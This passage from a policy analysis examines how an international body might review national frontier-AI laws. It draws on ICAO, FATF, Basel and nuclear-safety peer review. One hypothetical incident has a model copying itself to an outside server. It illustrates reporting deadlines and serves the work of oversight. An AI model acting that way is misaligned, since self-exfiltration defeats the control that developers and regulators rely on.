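This support could help a state that wants to regulate AI but has no experts. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. But the framework is so far a list of topics to negotiate. No topic on the list would have a body review national law, and "independent oversight" applies to models.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that any sale of AI to a country should be conditional on the country being able to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. A small state could ask for this term without waiting for a global body, but it might lack the bargaining power to get it. The term would also protect only the buyer, since the developer's home country could leave its own rules unchanged.

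A more formal body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is being set up in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president also signed the Call for Control two months later, so governments can evidently support both. Xinhua reported broad aims, such as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair, which could cover anything from training courses to a serious system of review.

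### Who would accept an international body

Guterres welcomed the Call for Control on the day of its launch and repeated its proposal for an institution that sets standards and enables verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The next day he told the General Assembly that independent oversight should back the risk framework, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so any negotiation will depend on his successor as well as member states.

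The United States is unlikely to welcome IAIO findings on its own laws, since it has opposed much weaker bodies. In February 2026 it requested a recorded vote on appointing 40 experts to a UN scientific panel on AI. The panel only assesses existing research, but the American delegate called it and a related UN dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

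France brought the subject to the Security Council on 23 September, in the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explained that this argument would put AI within the Council's remit. If the Council accepted this reasoning, it could have a basis for binding measures.

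Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, repeated his objection of a year earlier to international control. He said that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He added that American representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. He therefore seems to object to an outside body with authority over national choices. The United States has not refused all cooperation, since it reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents that same month.

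Chinese officials sound more favourable. A foreign ministry spokesperson said China wanted the UN to play the main role in AI governance (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). At the Security Council, Ambassador Fu Cong attacked "digital hegemony" and the formation of an "us-versus-them clique" in technology (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). If Western states started an IAIO among themselves and withheld chips from everyone else, China would probably see them as such a clique. A UN body would meet that objection, but supporting the UN in general is a much smaller commitment than letting it examine Chinese law.

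AI companies have mostly asked for measures that governments might accept more easily. At the same Security Council meeting, Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models. Common standards would make it easier to compare B's testing rules with A's, but someone would still need the authority to make the comparison.

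None of these plans includes the strongest of the five powers, which is to order a government to adopt stricter rules and fine it for refusing.

| Proposal | Would it review national law? | Place on the scale of powers |
|---|---|---|
| IAIO, basic version | Yes, both statutes and enforcement | Rejection; each member decides whether to restrict trade |
| IAIO, strong version | Yes, both statutes and enforcement | Rejection; members must restrict trade to keep their certificates |
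| Belfield's International AI Agency | Yes, rules on frontier AI | Rejection; the state cannot import advanced chips |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | No, it audits developers | Closest to a backstop, because the audits apply whatever national law requires |
| Inspectorate modelled on the IAEA | No, it inspects AI projects | Demanding information, with referral to the Security Council |
| Institution in the Call for Control | Undecided | Undecided; "verification" might include demanding information |
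| Paris declaration | No | None; signatories publish findings about models |
| Bridgetown risk framework | Undecided | None yet |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not among its reported aims | None reported |

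## Comparing national rules with a common benchmark

The IAIO and Belfield's agency would both have to decide whether a country's AI rules are good enough. They could compare the rules with a common benchmark clause by clause, judge whether different rules give equal protection, or measure what enforcement achieves. A country could pass under one method and fail under another, so the choice of method partly determines which countries count as lagging.

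### Three ways to compare rules

Clause matching starts by breaking the benchmark into yes-or-no questions. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours becomes four questions: does the law define a serious incident, must developers report one, is there a deadline, and is it 72 hours or less? The examiner looks for the clause that answers each question and records the clause number so others can check. State B, which allows 15 days, gets three out of four. A UN Security Council committee keeps tables of this kind on national laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

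Examiners can compare a country's rules with a benchmark without visiting the country, and two careful examiners will usually get the same result. But a country gets full marks for copying a law that nobody enforces, and loses marks if it protects people in some other way.

Suppose State E has no reporting deadline because its regulator receives developers' safety logs automatically every night. E fails under clause matching. An examiner judging equivalence would first ask what the deadline is for, presumably to let a regulator warn others before the same fault causes harm elsewhere. The examiner would then find out how quickly E's regulator learns of incidents and how many it misses. If it usually knows within a day, and misses no more than a regulator that relies on reports, E should pass. Governments can argue about every step, as they have in trade disputes at the WTO.

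New York's RAISE Act already provides for a judgement of this kind. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, an office in the state's financial regulator will be able to approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting. If Congress set a longer reporting deadline but defined incidents more broadly, the office would have to decide whether the broader definition made up for the delay.

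Rules are easier to compare when legislatures state their purpose. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both declare an intent to create more transparency, in almost the same words, so an examiner can at least start from a shared purpose.

To measure results, the examiner looks at what happened under the law rather than at its wording. Suppose researchers and journalists uncover 20 serious incidents in each of two countries with identical laws. If developers had already reported 18 in one country and 3 in the other, the reporting rates are 90% and 15%. Of the three kinds of evidence, this is the best but also the hardest to get. A year without a disaster proves little, because disasters are rare and a country with no developers would have a perfect record.

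### How ICAO scores aviation oversight

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) uses parts of all three methods. It audits how well governments oversee aviation safety, using questions grouped under eight "critical elements". The table gives average scores for 159 states, from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
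|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Operating regulations | Detailed rules that follow international standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system and functions | An agency with enough money and staff | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Training and minimum qualifications | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
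| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before anyone may fly or operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Fixing known problems on time, by force if needed | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Auditors worked from 790 questions in the years 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one critical element and one subject area, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. The state has to supply the evidence, and if auditors can't find enough of it they mark the answer "not satisfactory". The effective implementation (EI) score is then a simple percentage:

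EI = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

A country that builds no aircraft can skip the questions on aircraft design and manufacture. Suppose this removes 90 questions and leaves 700. If the country satisfies 490 of them, it scores 70%. If it later fixes 35 of its failures and ICAO verifies the fixes, its score rises to 75%.

ICAO's one-page definition, *Effective Implementation*, counts only questions that auditors have examined, and notes that the questions cover only a sample of ICAO's standards. The score measures how well a government can supervise the people who are supposed to follow aviation rules, so a score of 75% does not mean that a country follows three quarters of the world's aviation rules.

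Reading a state's laws is not enough to judge its safety oversight, because strong legislation doesn't always come with success in resolving safety issues. ICAO's Western and Central African region now averages 82.6% for legislation, compared with 69.0% for Asia and the Pacific. But it averages only 35.7% for resolving safety issues, compared with 57.1% for Asia and the Pacific. Globally, the average score for qualified staff rose almost 15 points in ten years, while the score for resolving safety issues rose only 2.

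### Why FATF keeps two sets of marks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under the methodology that FATF (2022) adopted for its fifth round of evaluations, assessors rate a country's laws as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of 40 recommendations. They separately judge how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as police using financial intelligence and courts punishing money launderers.

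A country can do well on the recommendations but badly on the outcomes. It might meet the recommendations by making money laundering a crime, setting up an office to receive banks' reports of suspicious payments and letting regulators fine banks up to €5 million. But if four analysts have to handle 50,000 reports, the police never open a case and the largest fine so far is €2,000, the system isn't stopping much money laundering.

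FATF assesses fines under both legal compliance and effectiveness. It checks whether the law allows a suitable range of penalties for the first, and whether actual penalties deter anyone for the second. The country has to prove that its system works. FATF tells assessors that if the country offers no evidence, they "can only conclude that the system is not effective".

According to CoinGeek, a news site about digital currencies, FATF rated 76% of countries satisfactory on legal compliance, up from 36% in 2012, but only 21% on effectiveness. The exact gap means little because the two ratings use different scales, but its direction matches ICAO's results, since changing a law is easier than getting an agency to do its job.

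Governments can game measures of results. A government that wants more convictions can pursue easy cases and neglect the dangerous ones. FATF says its revised assessments will put more emphasis on each country's major risks partly for this reason. An AI regulator could similarly raise its inspection count by inspecting small, cooperative developers twenty times a year while never inspecting the largest one.

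FATF also assesses members of a supranational union individually, counting both the union's rules and their own. This would be awkward for frontier AI in Europe, because the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models across the whole EU. Grading France and Germany separately would largely mean assessing the same 36 AI Office staff twice. An AI body would do better to grade the EU as one jurisdiction on those rules, and its members on the rules they enforce themselves.

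### The 2026 tier study

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* applies some of these ideas to AI. It covers six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators and 130 yes-or-no items. Researchers searched legal databases, government gazettes, regulators' websites, incident databases and developers' technical documents. They rated each of the 24 countries from S down to D on every indicator.

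For incident reporting, a country reaches tier A only if it has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of officials receiving or handling a specific incident. Tier S also requires arrangements for sharing the information, plus either coverage of near misses or an official response to incidents listed in public databases. A country with a channel or a legal duty, but not both, earns B.

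The study counts tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The middle column below gives the share of ratings that reached them.

| Dimension | S or A | Countries at S or A on the strongest and weakest indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards, 16; government resources and implementation, 7 |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Spotting risks, 16; registering systems and detecting anomalies, 6 |
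| Cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Joining international mechanisms, 14; cross-border warnings and exercises, 7 |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure, 10; incident reporting, 6 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research, 11; control over deployment, 5 |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents, about 8; data, supply chains and open models, 5 |

AI governance seems to have the same weakness as aviation. Twice as many countries take part in international mechanisms as have stable arrangements for warning each other.

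The study charts the countries side by side without giving them overall scores. The World Internet Conference does compare income groups. It found that the eight upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, had about the same overall readiness as the three in the poorest group (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), though with different gaps. A sample of three is too small to support broad conclusions about lower-income countries.

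### What a public search misses

A published law can show that a regulator is allowed to inspect a developer, but usually not whether the inspectors understood what they saw, whether a private warning led to a fix, or whether officials dropped a case after a minister phoned them. The study's researchers recorded a "no" for any item if they found no evidence for it in their sources. A secretive government with good inspectors could therefore get the same mark as a government with none.

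Confidentiality can also be deliberate and sensible. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. This protects developers' security and trade secrets, but it also prevents outside researchers from seeing whether the state handled a particular report well. The state must publish anonymised totals from 2027, which will help a little. California could still lose marks for justified confidentiality under a rule that requires a published record of specific incidents.

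ICAO seems to have learned this lesson. It verifies some corrections from its headquarters, mainly those to legislation, regulations, policies and procedures, but it has to send someone to verify the rest. An AI body would probably need at least to see inspection records in confidence and interview the inspectors. That is more than a survey of websites but much less than access to a developer's model.

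### Four sets of AI rules side by side

Under one possible benchmark, national rules must cover the most capable models and require a risk assessment, incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit. For China, the comparison covers the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services.

| | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's Interim Measures |
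|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope threshold | Presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Above 10^26 operations; extra duties depend on revenue | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Risk assessment | Developers must evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Published safety framework; catastrophic risk assessments go to the state | Published safety framework with risk thresholds | Security assessment for services able to sway or mobilise the public |
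| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code gives 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Prompt reporting of illegal content, with no fixed number of hours |
| Independent audit | No yearly audit; the code asks for outside evaluators in many cases | None | None | None, though regulators may inspect |

The California figures match those in Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the duty to send risk assessments to the state's emergency office. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a recent amendment replaced a test based on computing power with New York's revenue test.

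When the laws are compared clause by clause, only New York's meets the 72-hour deadline. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call this a marked departure from California's law. But the two states may start counting at different moments. California counts from the discovery of an incident. According to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident occurred.

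Suppose a developer notices on 1 March that a model has copied itself to an outside server, but does not determine until 20 March that this was a critical safety incident. If 1 March counts as the discovery, the report to California is due by 16 March, 15 days after discovery, and the report to New York is due by 23 March, 72 hours after the determination. An examiner who compared only "15 days" with "72 hours" would miss that California gets the earlier report despite its longer deadline.

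China's result also depends on the method. Its Interim Measures set no deadline in hours, so they fail under clause matching. But separate Chinese cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require most network operators to report larger incidents within four hours. An examiner judging equivalence could count those rules wherever an AI incident is also a cybersecurity incident. They fall outside the World Internet Conference's study, which excludes general cybersecurity law.

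None of the four requires a yearly independent audit. New York considered requiring one, but its final act leaves out third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that had a 72-hour deadline. So all four, including the EU, would fail this fairly modest benchmark, and American states have already backed away from two of its requirements. The benchmark's drafters would have to decide whether the audit is essential or only desirable.

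### Why a total score can hide a gap

Suppose the examiner marks each of the four requirements out of 10 and passes any country with at least 28 points out of 40. State F gets 10 for scope, 10 for risk assessment, 9 for incident reporting and 0 for audits. It passes with 29, even though no independent body checks its developers. State G gets 6 for each requirement and fails with 24.

Giving audits more weight would catch F, but the trick doesn't work if every requirement is essential. Say there are n requirements whose weights add up to 1, and a country passes if its weighted score reaches T. A country that perfectly meets everything except requirement i scores 1 − wᵢ. To fail that country, the examiner needs wᵢ to be larger than 1 − T. For this to hold for every requirement, the weights together must exceed n(1 − T). Since they add up to 1:

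1 > n(1 − T), so T > 1 − 1/n

If a country that misses any one requirement is to fail, the pass mark has to be above 75% with four equally weighted requirements and above 95.5% with 22, the number of indicators in the tier study. At 95.5%, a country with a few small faults fails along with one that has no incident reporting at all.

Minimum scores solve the problem more directly. If a country must score at least 5 on each requirement to pass, whatever its total, F fails and G passes. The body can still publish totals to show which passing countries are doing better.

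ICAO's overall score has the same weakness. If 40 of a country's 700 applicable questions concerned the resolution of safety issues, the country could fail all 40 and still score 94%. This is one reason to read the separate scores for each critical element. ICAO also calculates a score for "priority" questions, those with a significant impact on operational safety, and tells states with low scores on these to act urgently. FATF's assessors can rate a country non-compliant on a recommendation because of a single serious deficiency, even if it meets the other criteria. The tier study doesn't add up points either. A country must meet the conditions listed for a tier to be placed in it.

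But a minimum can be set on the wrong thing. In the tier study, one indicator combines registration of AI systems with auditing and anomaly detection. A country with no registration or filing scheme can't score above C on it, even if its inspectors audit every large developer each month. A minimum should protect the requirement's purpose, which here is surely to know what the systems are doing.

### Thresholds, promises and future laws

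The four laws define their scope by computing operations, dollar amounts and whether the public can use a service. These measures can't be converted into one another, so it makes more sense to compare the laws by checking which of them cover each model on a list.

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules but below the American thresholds. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is covered in all three Western jurisdictions, though California and New York exempt it from the duties that apply only to large developers. A small chatbot trained with 10^22 operations and used by millions of people in China falls only under the Chinese measures. A powerful model used only by a laboratory's own staff falls outside the Chinese measures, but California requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of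 internal use.

Every year, the body could count how many of, say, the world's 20 most capable models each national law covers. If one law covers 18 and another covers 12, the two can be compared even if their legislators chose different units.

Voluntary regimes are harder to assess against a benchmark. Suppose developers in State V have only promised independent testing, but last year they carried it out for 19 of their 20 new models, compared with 14 of 20 in State W, which requires testing by law. V did better that year, but a body issuing a certificate for the next three years should still worry about the developer that skipped the test. V had no power to act against that developer, which may have skipped the test because it expected a bad result.

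FATF handles this fairly well because it marks law and results separately. V would get a low mark for law and a high one for results, and readers could see both. The tier study is less consistent. A country can get an A for independent verification through a voluntary certification scheme with published findings, but it can get an A for disclosure only if the law requires disclosure.

Laws that have passed but not yet taken effect should earn no marks, although the body can mention them. FATF counts only measures in force by the end of the assessors' visit. Under this rule, New York would get no credit for the RAISE Act in December 2026 and full legal credit a month later, which seems harsh but is at least clear. A law can also take effect before regulators have the power to enforce it fully. In early 2026, before the Commission could impose fines, an examiner would have found the EU's law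 in force but with very little means of enforcement.

The tier study sets a much lower bar here. Its indicator on laws gives a B to a country that has only submitted an AI bill to its legislature. If a regulator there has also opened an investigation into one AI product, the country gets an A, and the study counts it as having relatively stable arrangements. Governments submit many bills that never pass, so an international body should not copy this rule.

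### Keeping the benchmark up to date

When the body adds requirements, scores may fall in countries that have changed nothing. The country that satisfied 490 of 700 aviation questions scored 70%. If a new edition adds 50 questions and the country satisfies 10 of them, its score drops to 66.7% (500 of 750), even though its oversight is no worse.

ICAO recalculates scores after each revision and gives states some warning. It published a new edition of its questions in late 2024 for use in audits after 1 July 2025, giving states more than eight months to prepare, and few parliaments could amend a law much faster than that. An AI body could publish scores under both the old and new editions for a year, so that a minister can tell whether the country did worse or the test got harder.

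New questions also cost money. ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* warned that there was no limit on how many questions ICAO could add, and that the burden on states and on ICAO could keep growing. It argued that a new aviation standard does not always need a new question. For AI, one question about whether a regulator can order tests for newly discovered dangers could replace a dozen about particular dangers, and could also cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

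ICAO compared repeat audits of the same countries and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. Changes this large are a reason to give AI certificates an expiry date.

### Who writes the benchmark, and who checks the tests

The tier study shows how much discretion a benchmark's drafters have in choosing its criteria. Its Beijing-based writing group worked with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge and contributors that included Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. To reach tier S for its laws, a country must have legal provisions on AI-generated content, a requirement that suits China. A country without such provisions can't reach tier S, even if it has strict rules on dangerous capabilities.

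There are good reasons to label synthetic content, so this doesn't show that anybody rigged the study. A group in Washington might have given more weight to testing for biological weapons, and a group in Brussels to fundamental rights. The simplest protection is to publish every yes-or-no answer with its evidence, so that critics can apply their own conditions and see whether the result changes. A government will find it hard to blame the drafters if it fails under both a list drafted in Beijing and one drafted in Brussels.

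National AI safety institutes could do the more technical part of the work. Several of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have run joint tests of models, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents, and in February 2026 the network published areas of agreement on how to run automated evaluations.

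Agreement on methods matters because almost any test can satisfy a rule that only requires developers to "test the model". Suppose country A's laboratory finds that a model completes a dangerous hacking task in 40% of attempts, while country B's finds 5% for the same model. B's testers may have given it less time or worse tools. Both countries would pass a clause-by-clause comparison of their rules, but only A's test would have alerted anyone to the danger.

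The network could check this by sending every national laboratory the same model, perhaps with a weakness planted by the organisers, and comparing their findings. Medical laboratories already do similar checks with blood samples. The World Internet Conference suggests starting with joint evaluations and exploring mutual recognition of results later. That order seems right, since no country should accept another's test before seeing it work.

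The institutes would be less suitable as judges of each other's laws because most are arms of the governments under review. The British institute, for example, would be in an awkward position if it had to report that Britain has no binding frontier AI law. The network's ten founding members in 2024 included the United States, Britain and the EU but not China. If the network wrote the benchmark alone, China could raise the same objection that the United States might raise against the tier study. The network could more easily certify that a laboratory's tests work and leave the international body to grade governments.

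## Review that ends in a published finding

Suppose the international body publishes a finding that State B's law is too weak because it lets developers test their own models and take 15 days to report an incident. If the body can do nothing else, B keeps its access to foreign markets and pays no fine. Whether the law changes then depends on people inside B and on how much its government cares about outsiders' opinions.

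### How publicity could change a law

A review may teach officials that their loose rules are more dangerous than they thought. In the earlier model of regulatory competition, B keeps its loose rules when its gain, G, is larger than sH, its residents' share of the expected harm. Suppose G is 5 and s is 10%. If B's ministers think H is 20, they expect a harm of 2 to their own residents and keep the rules. If the review convinces them that H is closer to 100, they expect a harm of about 10 and have reason to adopt stricter rules, even if nobody else reads the finding.

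The finding can also help people in B who already wanted a stricter law. Ministers can easily dismiss an opposition MP who complains about the 15 days, but that is harder when foreign regulators agree with her and name twenty countries that manage 72 hours. This only works where critics are free to use the evidence.

Finally, a bad finding can damage B's reputation, which gives B a reason to tighten loose rules, as a fine would. The damage may be large for a government that likes to host AI summits. A haven might even benefit, since a finding that it rarely inspects developers could attract those who want loose rules.

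Officials will probably admit more to reviewers in private, but critics and journalists can use the findings only if they are published. A body that relies on publicity therefore has to accept less candour from officials.

### The EU's bad grade in banking

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum standards for bank capital, the funding from a bank's owners that can absorb losses. Its decisions have no legal force (Basel Committee 2025), so its members have to write the standards into their own laws. Since 2012, teams of officials from other members have compared those laws with the standards and published grades.

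The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) covered the EU. Reviewers from Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States rated eight of the 14 parts of the EU's rules compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. The overall grade was "materially non-compliant", the second lowest of four and, according to Bloomberg's *Basel Faults EU for Deviations From International Bank Standards*, the lowest any member had received until then. The EU got no credit for rules that were stricter than the standards.

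One gap was a discount on the capital that banks must hold against loans to small and medium-sized firms. Under the older standards, an ordinary €1 million business loan required €80,000 of capital, or 8%. The new standards added a buffer that raised this to €105,000, or 10.5%. For loans to these smaller firms, EU law multiplied the normal requirement by 0.7619 (8 divided by 10.5), which brought it back to €80,000 and cancelled the increase.

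A more serious gap concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A derivative loses value when the other party looks more likely to default, and the standards require banks to hold capital against this risk. The EU exempted banks' contracts with pension funds, many public bodies and some non-financial companies from this requirement.

| Gap found in 2014 | The EU's position at the time | What happened later |
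|---|---|---|
| Discount on loans to smaller firms | A deliberate choice, due for review by 2017 | The EU extended it to larger loans in 2019 and kept it in 2024 |
| Exemptions for derivatives | Too early to legislate while Basel was revising its standard | Basel revised the standard; the EU kept the exemptions |
| Standard risk weights, often zero, for government debt at banks that otherwise use their own models | Would limit the practice over time | Basel's 2017 standards let banks choose models for one class of loans at a time |
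| Splitting a mortgage so that the safer part needs less capital | The Basel text allows it | Basel's 2017 standards expressly allow a form of splitting |

According to the Basel Committee, EU authorities dealt with several of the reviewers' initial findings during the review, before the grade came out. Some of these fixes were probably due anyway, since the EU was still issuing the technical standards that its new law required.

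Under the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), a government sees a draft with preliminary grades about three months before publication. It then has at most a few weeks to change its rules before the deadline. A regulator that can amend a rule by itself may meet that deadline, but a parliament almost certainly can't.

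The two gaps that EU legislators had chosen on purpose survived. In its reply, reprinted by Mondo Visione, the European Commission explained that legislators had introduced the discount to avoid negative effects from the new standards. Bundesbank's *The EU banking package* confirms that the legislators later left it unchanged. A more recent note by the consultancy iason still refers to the exemptions for derivatives.

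Domestic critics used the standards as evidence. In 2022 the European Central Bank (ECB) warned that the deviations in a new Commission proposal would leave "pockets of risks" and argued that faithful implementation mattered for the EU's international credibility. According to KPMG's summary, the ECB saw no prudential justification for the derivatives exemptions. The ECB failed to persuade the legislators despite its expertise, so a few AI researchers citing a report on State B might not do much better.

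The last two rows of the table show a problem with judging a review by whether the gap closes. Basel's standards moved towards the EU's practice, and they also gave many loans to smaller firms a lower risk weight. Nine EU countries and the ECB sat on the committee that wrote them. The changes may have been sensible, and there is no good evidence that the bad grade caused them. But if the United States or China helped to write an AI benchmark, it could also close a gap by changing the benchmark.

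The Basel Committee does not always check what happens after a review. Authorities in 14 jurisdictions wrote their own follow-up reports, which the Committee published without evaluating the actions they described (Basel Committee, 2017). The Committee did say that many jurisdictions had amended their rules after its findings.

The standards have been adopted fairly widely for rules without legal force. By October 2025, the revised credit risk standards were in effect in around 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee (2025). It is hard to say how much of this is due to the reviews, because the members had already agreed to the standards and banks have their own reasons to want similar rules across borders.

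That same month the Committee renamed the grade the EU had received in 2014 from "materially non-compliant" to "partially non-compliant", to make the order of the grades clearer. But the new name sounds milder, which matters when the grade is the only penalty.

### Nuclear safety after Fukushima

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, governments review each other. Roughly every three years, each member writes a report on how it meets its obligations. Other members send written questions, and officials then meet in groups to discuss the answers. Nobody gives a grade or imposes a penalty. Article 27 keeps the discussions confidential, though many governments publish their own reports.

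The obligations are general. For example, a country that cannot bring an old reactor up to standard must shut it down "as soon as practically possible", and it may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when setting the date. It is hard to prove that a government has broken a duty like this.

Article 8 is more specific and requires members to effectively separate their nuclear regulator from any body that promotes nuclear power. Japan's regulator nevertheless belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Members held four review meetings between 1999 and 2008, but Japan kept this arrangement. In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a commission appointed by Japan's parliament later blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. Japan opened a more independent regulator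 in September 2012.

This is only one case, and peer review may have prevented accidents that nobody will hear about. But Japan had plenty of experts, a free press and a fairly clear duty that others could ask about, and four rounds of polite questions still did not get it to move its regulator out of a ministry. An AI body should not expect such questions to close down a profitable haven.

After the accident, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site. The same aim would guide upgrades at older plants. In 2015 the members could not agree on the amendment, so they adopted similar principles in the non-binding Vienna Declaration and promised to report on them. The EU had already written a similar objective into binding law in 2014.

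### Companies that report on themselves

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a framework for companies to report how they apply the code. Companies answer questions about subjects such as risk assessment, security and labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit or grade them.

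Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025), the OECD found that larger technology companies generally described more developed practices, and that few other organisations used tools such as watermarks to show where content came from. It also recommended clearer shared terms because the answers were hard to compare.

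Companies can learn from each other's reports, and journalists can check whether a company did what it claimed. But the evaluation examined what companies wrote about their practices, so it doesn't show whether reporting made any of them safer. The companies that choose to report are also likely to be those with good practices to describe.

The framework would do even less about a lagging state. It doesn't cover whether State B's law is adequate, and developers in State C can leave the form blank.

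Governments' reports about themselves have similar problems. Under the International Health Regulations, states assess their own readiness for health emergencies each year. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (2025) reports that these scores are often challenged as unreliable because governments can manipulate them. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced external evaluations partly to deal with this, but those are voluntary too.

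### Can't comply or won't comply

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually keep their treaty commitments. When states don't, the main reasons are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time it takes to change a country's laws and economy, with deliberate cheating less common. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred reporting, discussion and technical help to sanctions, which are costly and often used only against weak states.

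George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered them in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high but thought this might just mean that treaties require little. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far states depart from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty requires states to give up more, so they have more to gain from cheating, and it takes a larger penalty to stop them.

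Suppose ten countries already require incident reports within 15 days. If a treaty sets the deadline at 15 days, compliance is 100%, but no country has changed its law. If the treaty sets it at 72 hours and six countries comply, compliance is 60%, but six countries have tightened their laws. An AI body that advertised its members' high compliance might just have set an easy standard.

The EU's banking rules contain both kinds of non-compliance. The dispute over insurance companies owned by banks looks like the kind that Chayes and Chayes described. The Commission drafted its rule in June 2011, but the Basel Committee did not clarify what it wanted until that December. The Committee accepted that the Commission had acted in good faith. The discount for smaller firms fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's account better. Its meaning was clear and the EU could have dropped it, but legislators wanted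 cheaper loans for these firms.

States also had something to lose under the WHO's 2010 code on recruiting health workers, which discourages rich countries from actively recruiting doctors and nurses from countries that are badly short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports on interviews in four high-income countries. Eleven months after the code's adoption, most interviewees saw no significant policy change as a direct result of it, and the findings were much the same after four years.

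So the effect of a review on an AI laggard depends a great deal on why it lags. A government that lacks engineers may welcome a review that lists what to build first, although it would still need money to hire them. In a government that is merely reluctant, the review could decide a close vote. A haven already knows what its rules allow and profits from them, so the reviewers would have little to teach it. The United States and China have enough expertise to regulate frontier AI, and either could dismiss a bad grade as political.

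In practice these reasons overlap. A haven has an incentive to claim that it lacks money, since a lack of capacity attracts help and sympathy. The body could test the claim by offering to pay for inspectors. If the government refused without a good reason, such as concern about developers' secrets, a lack of money would be a less likely explanation.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

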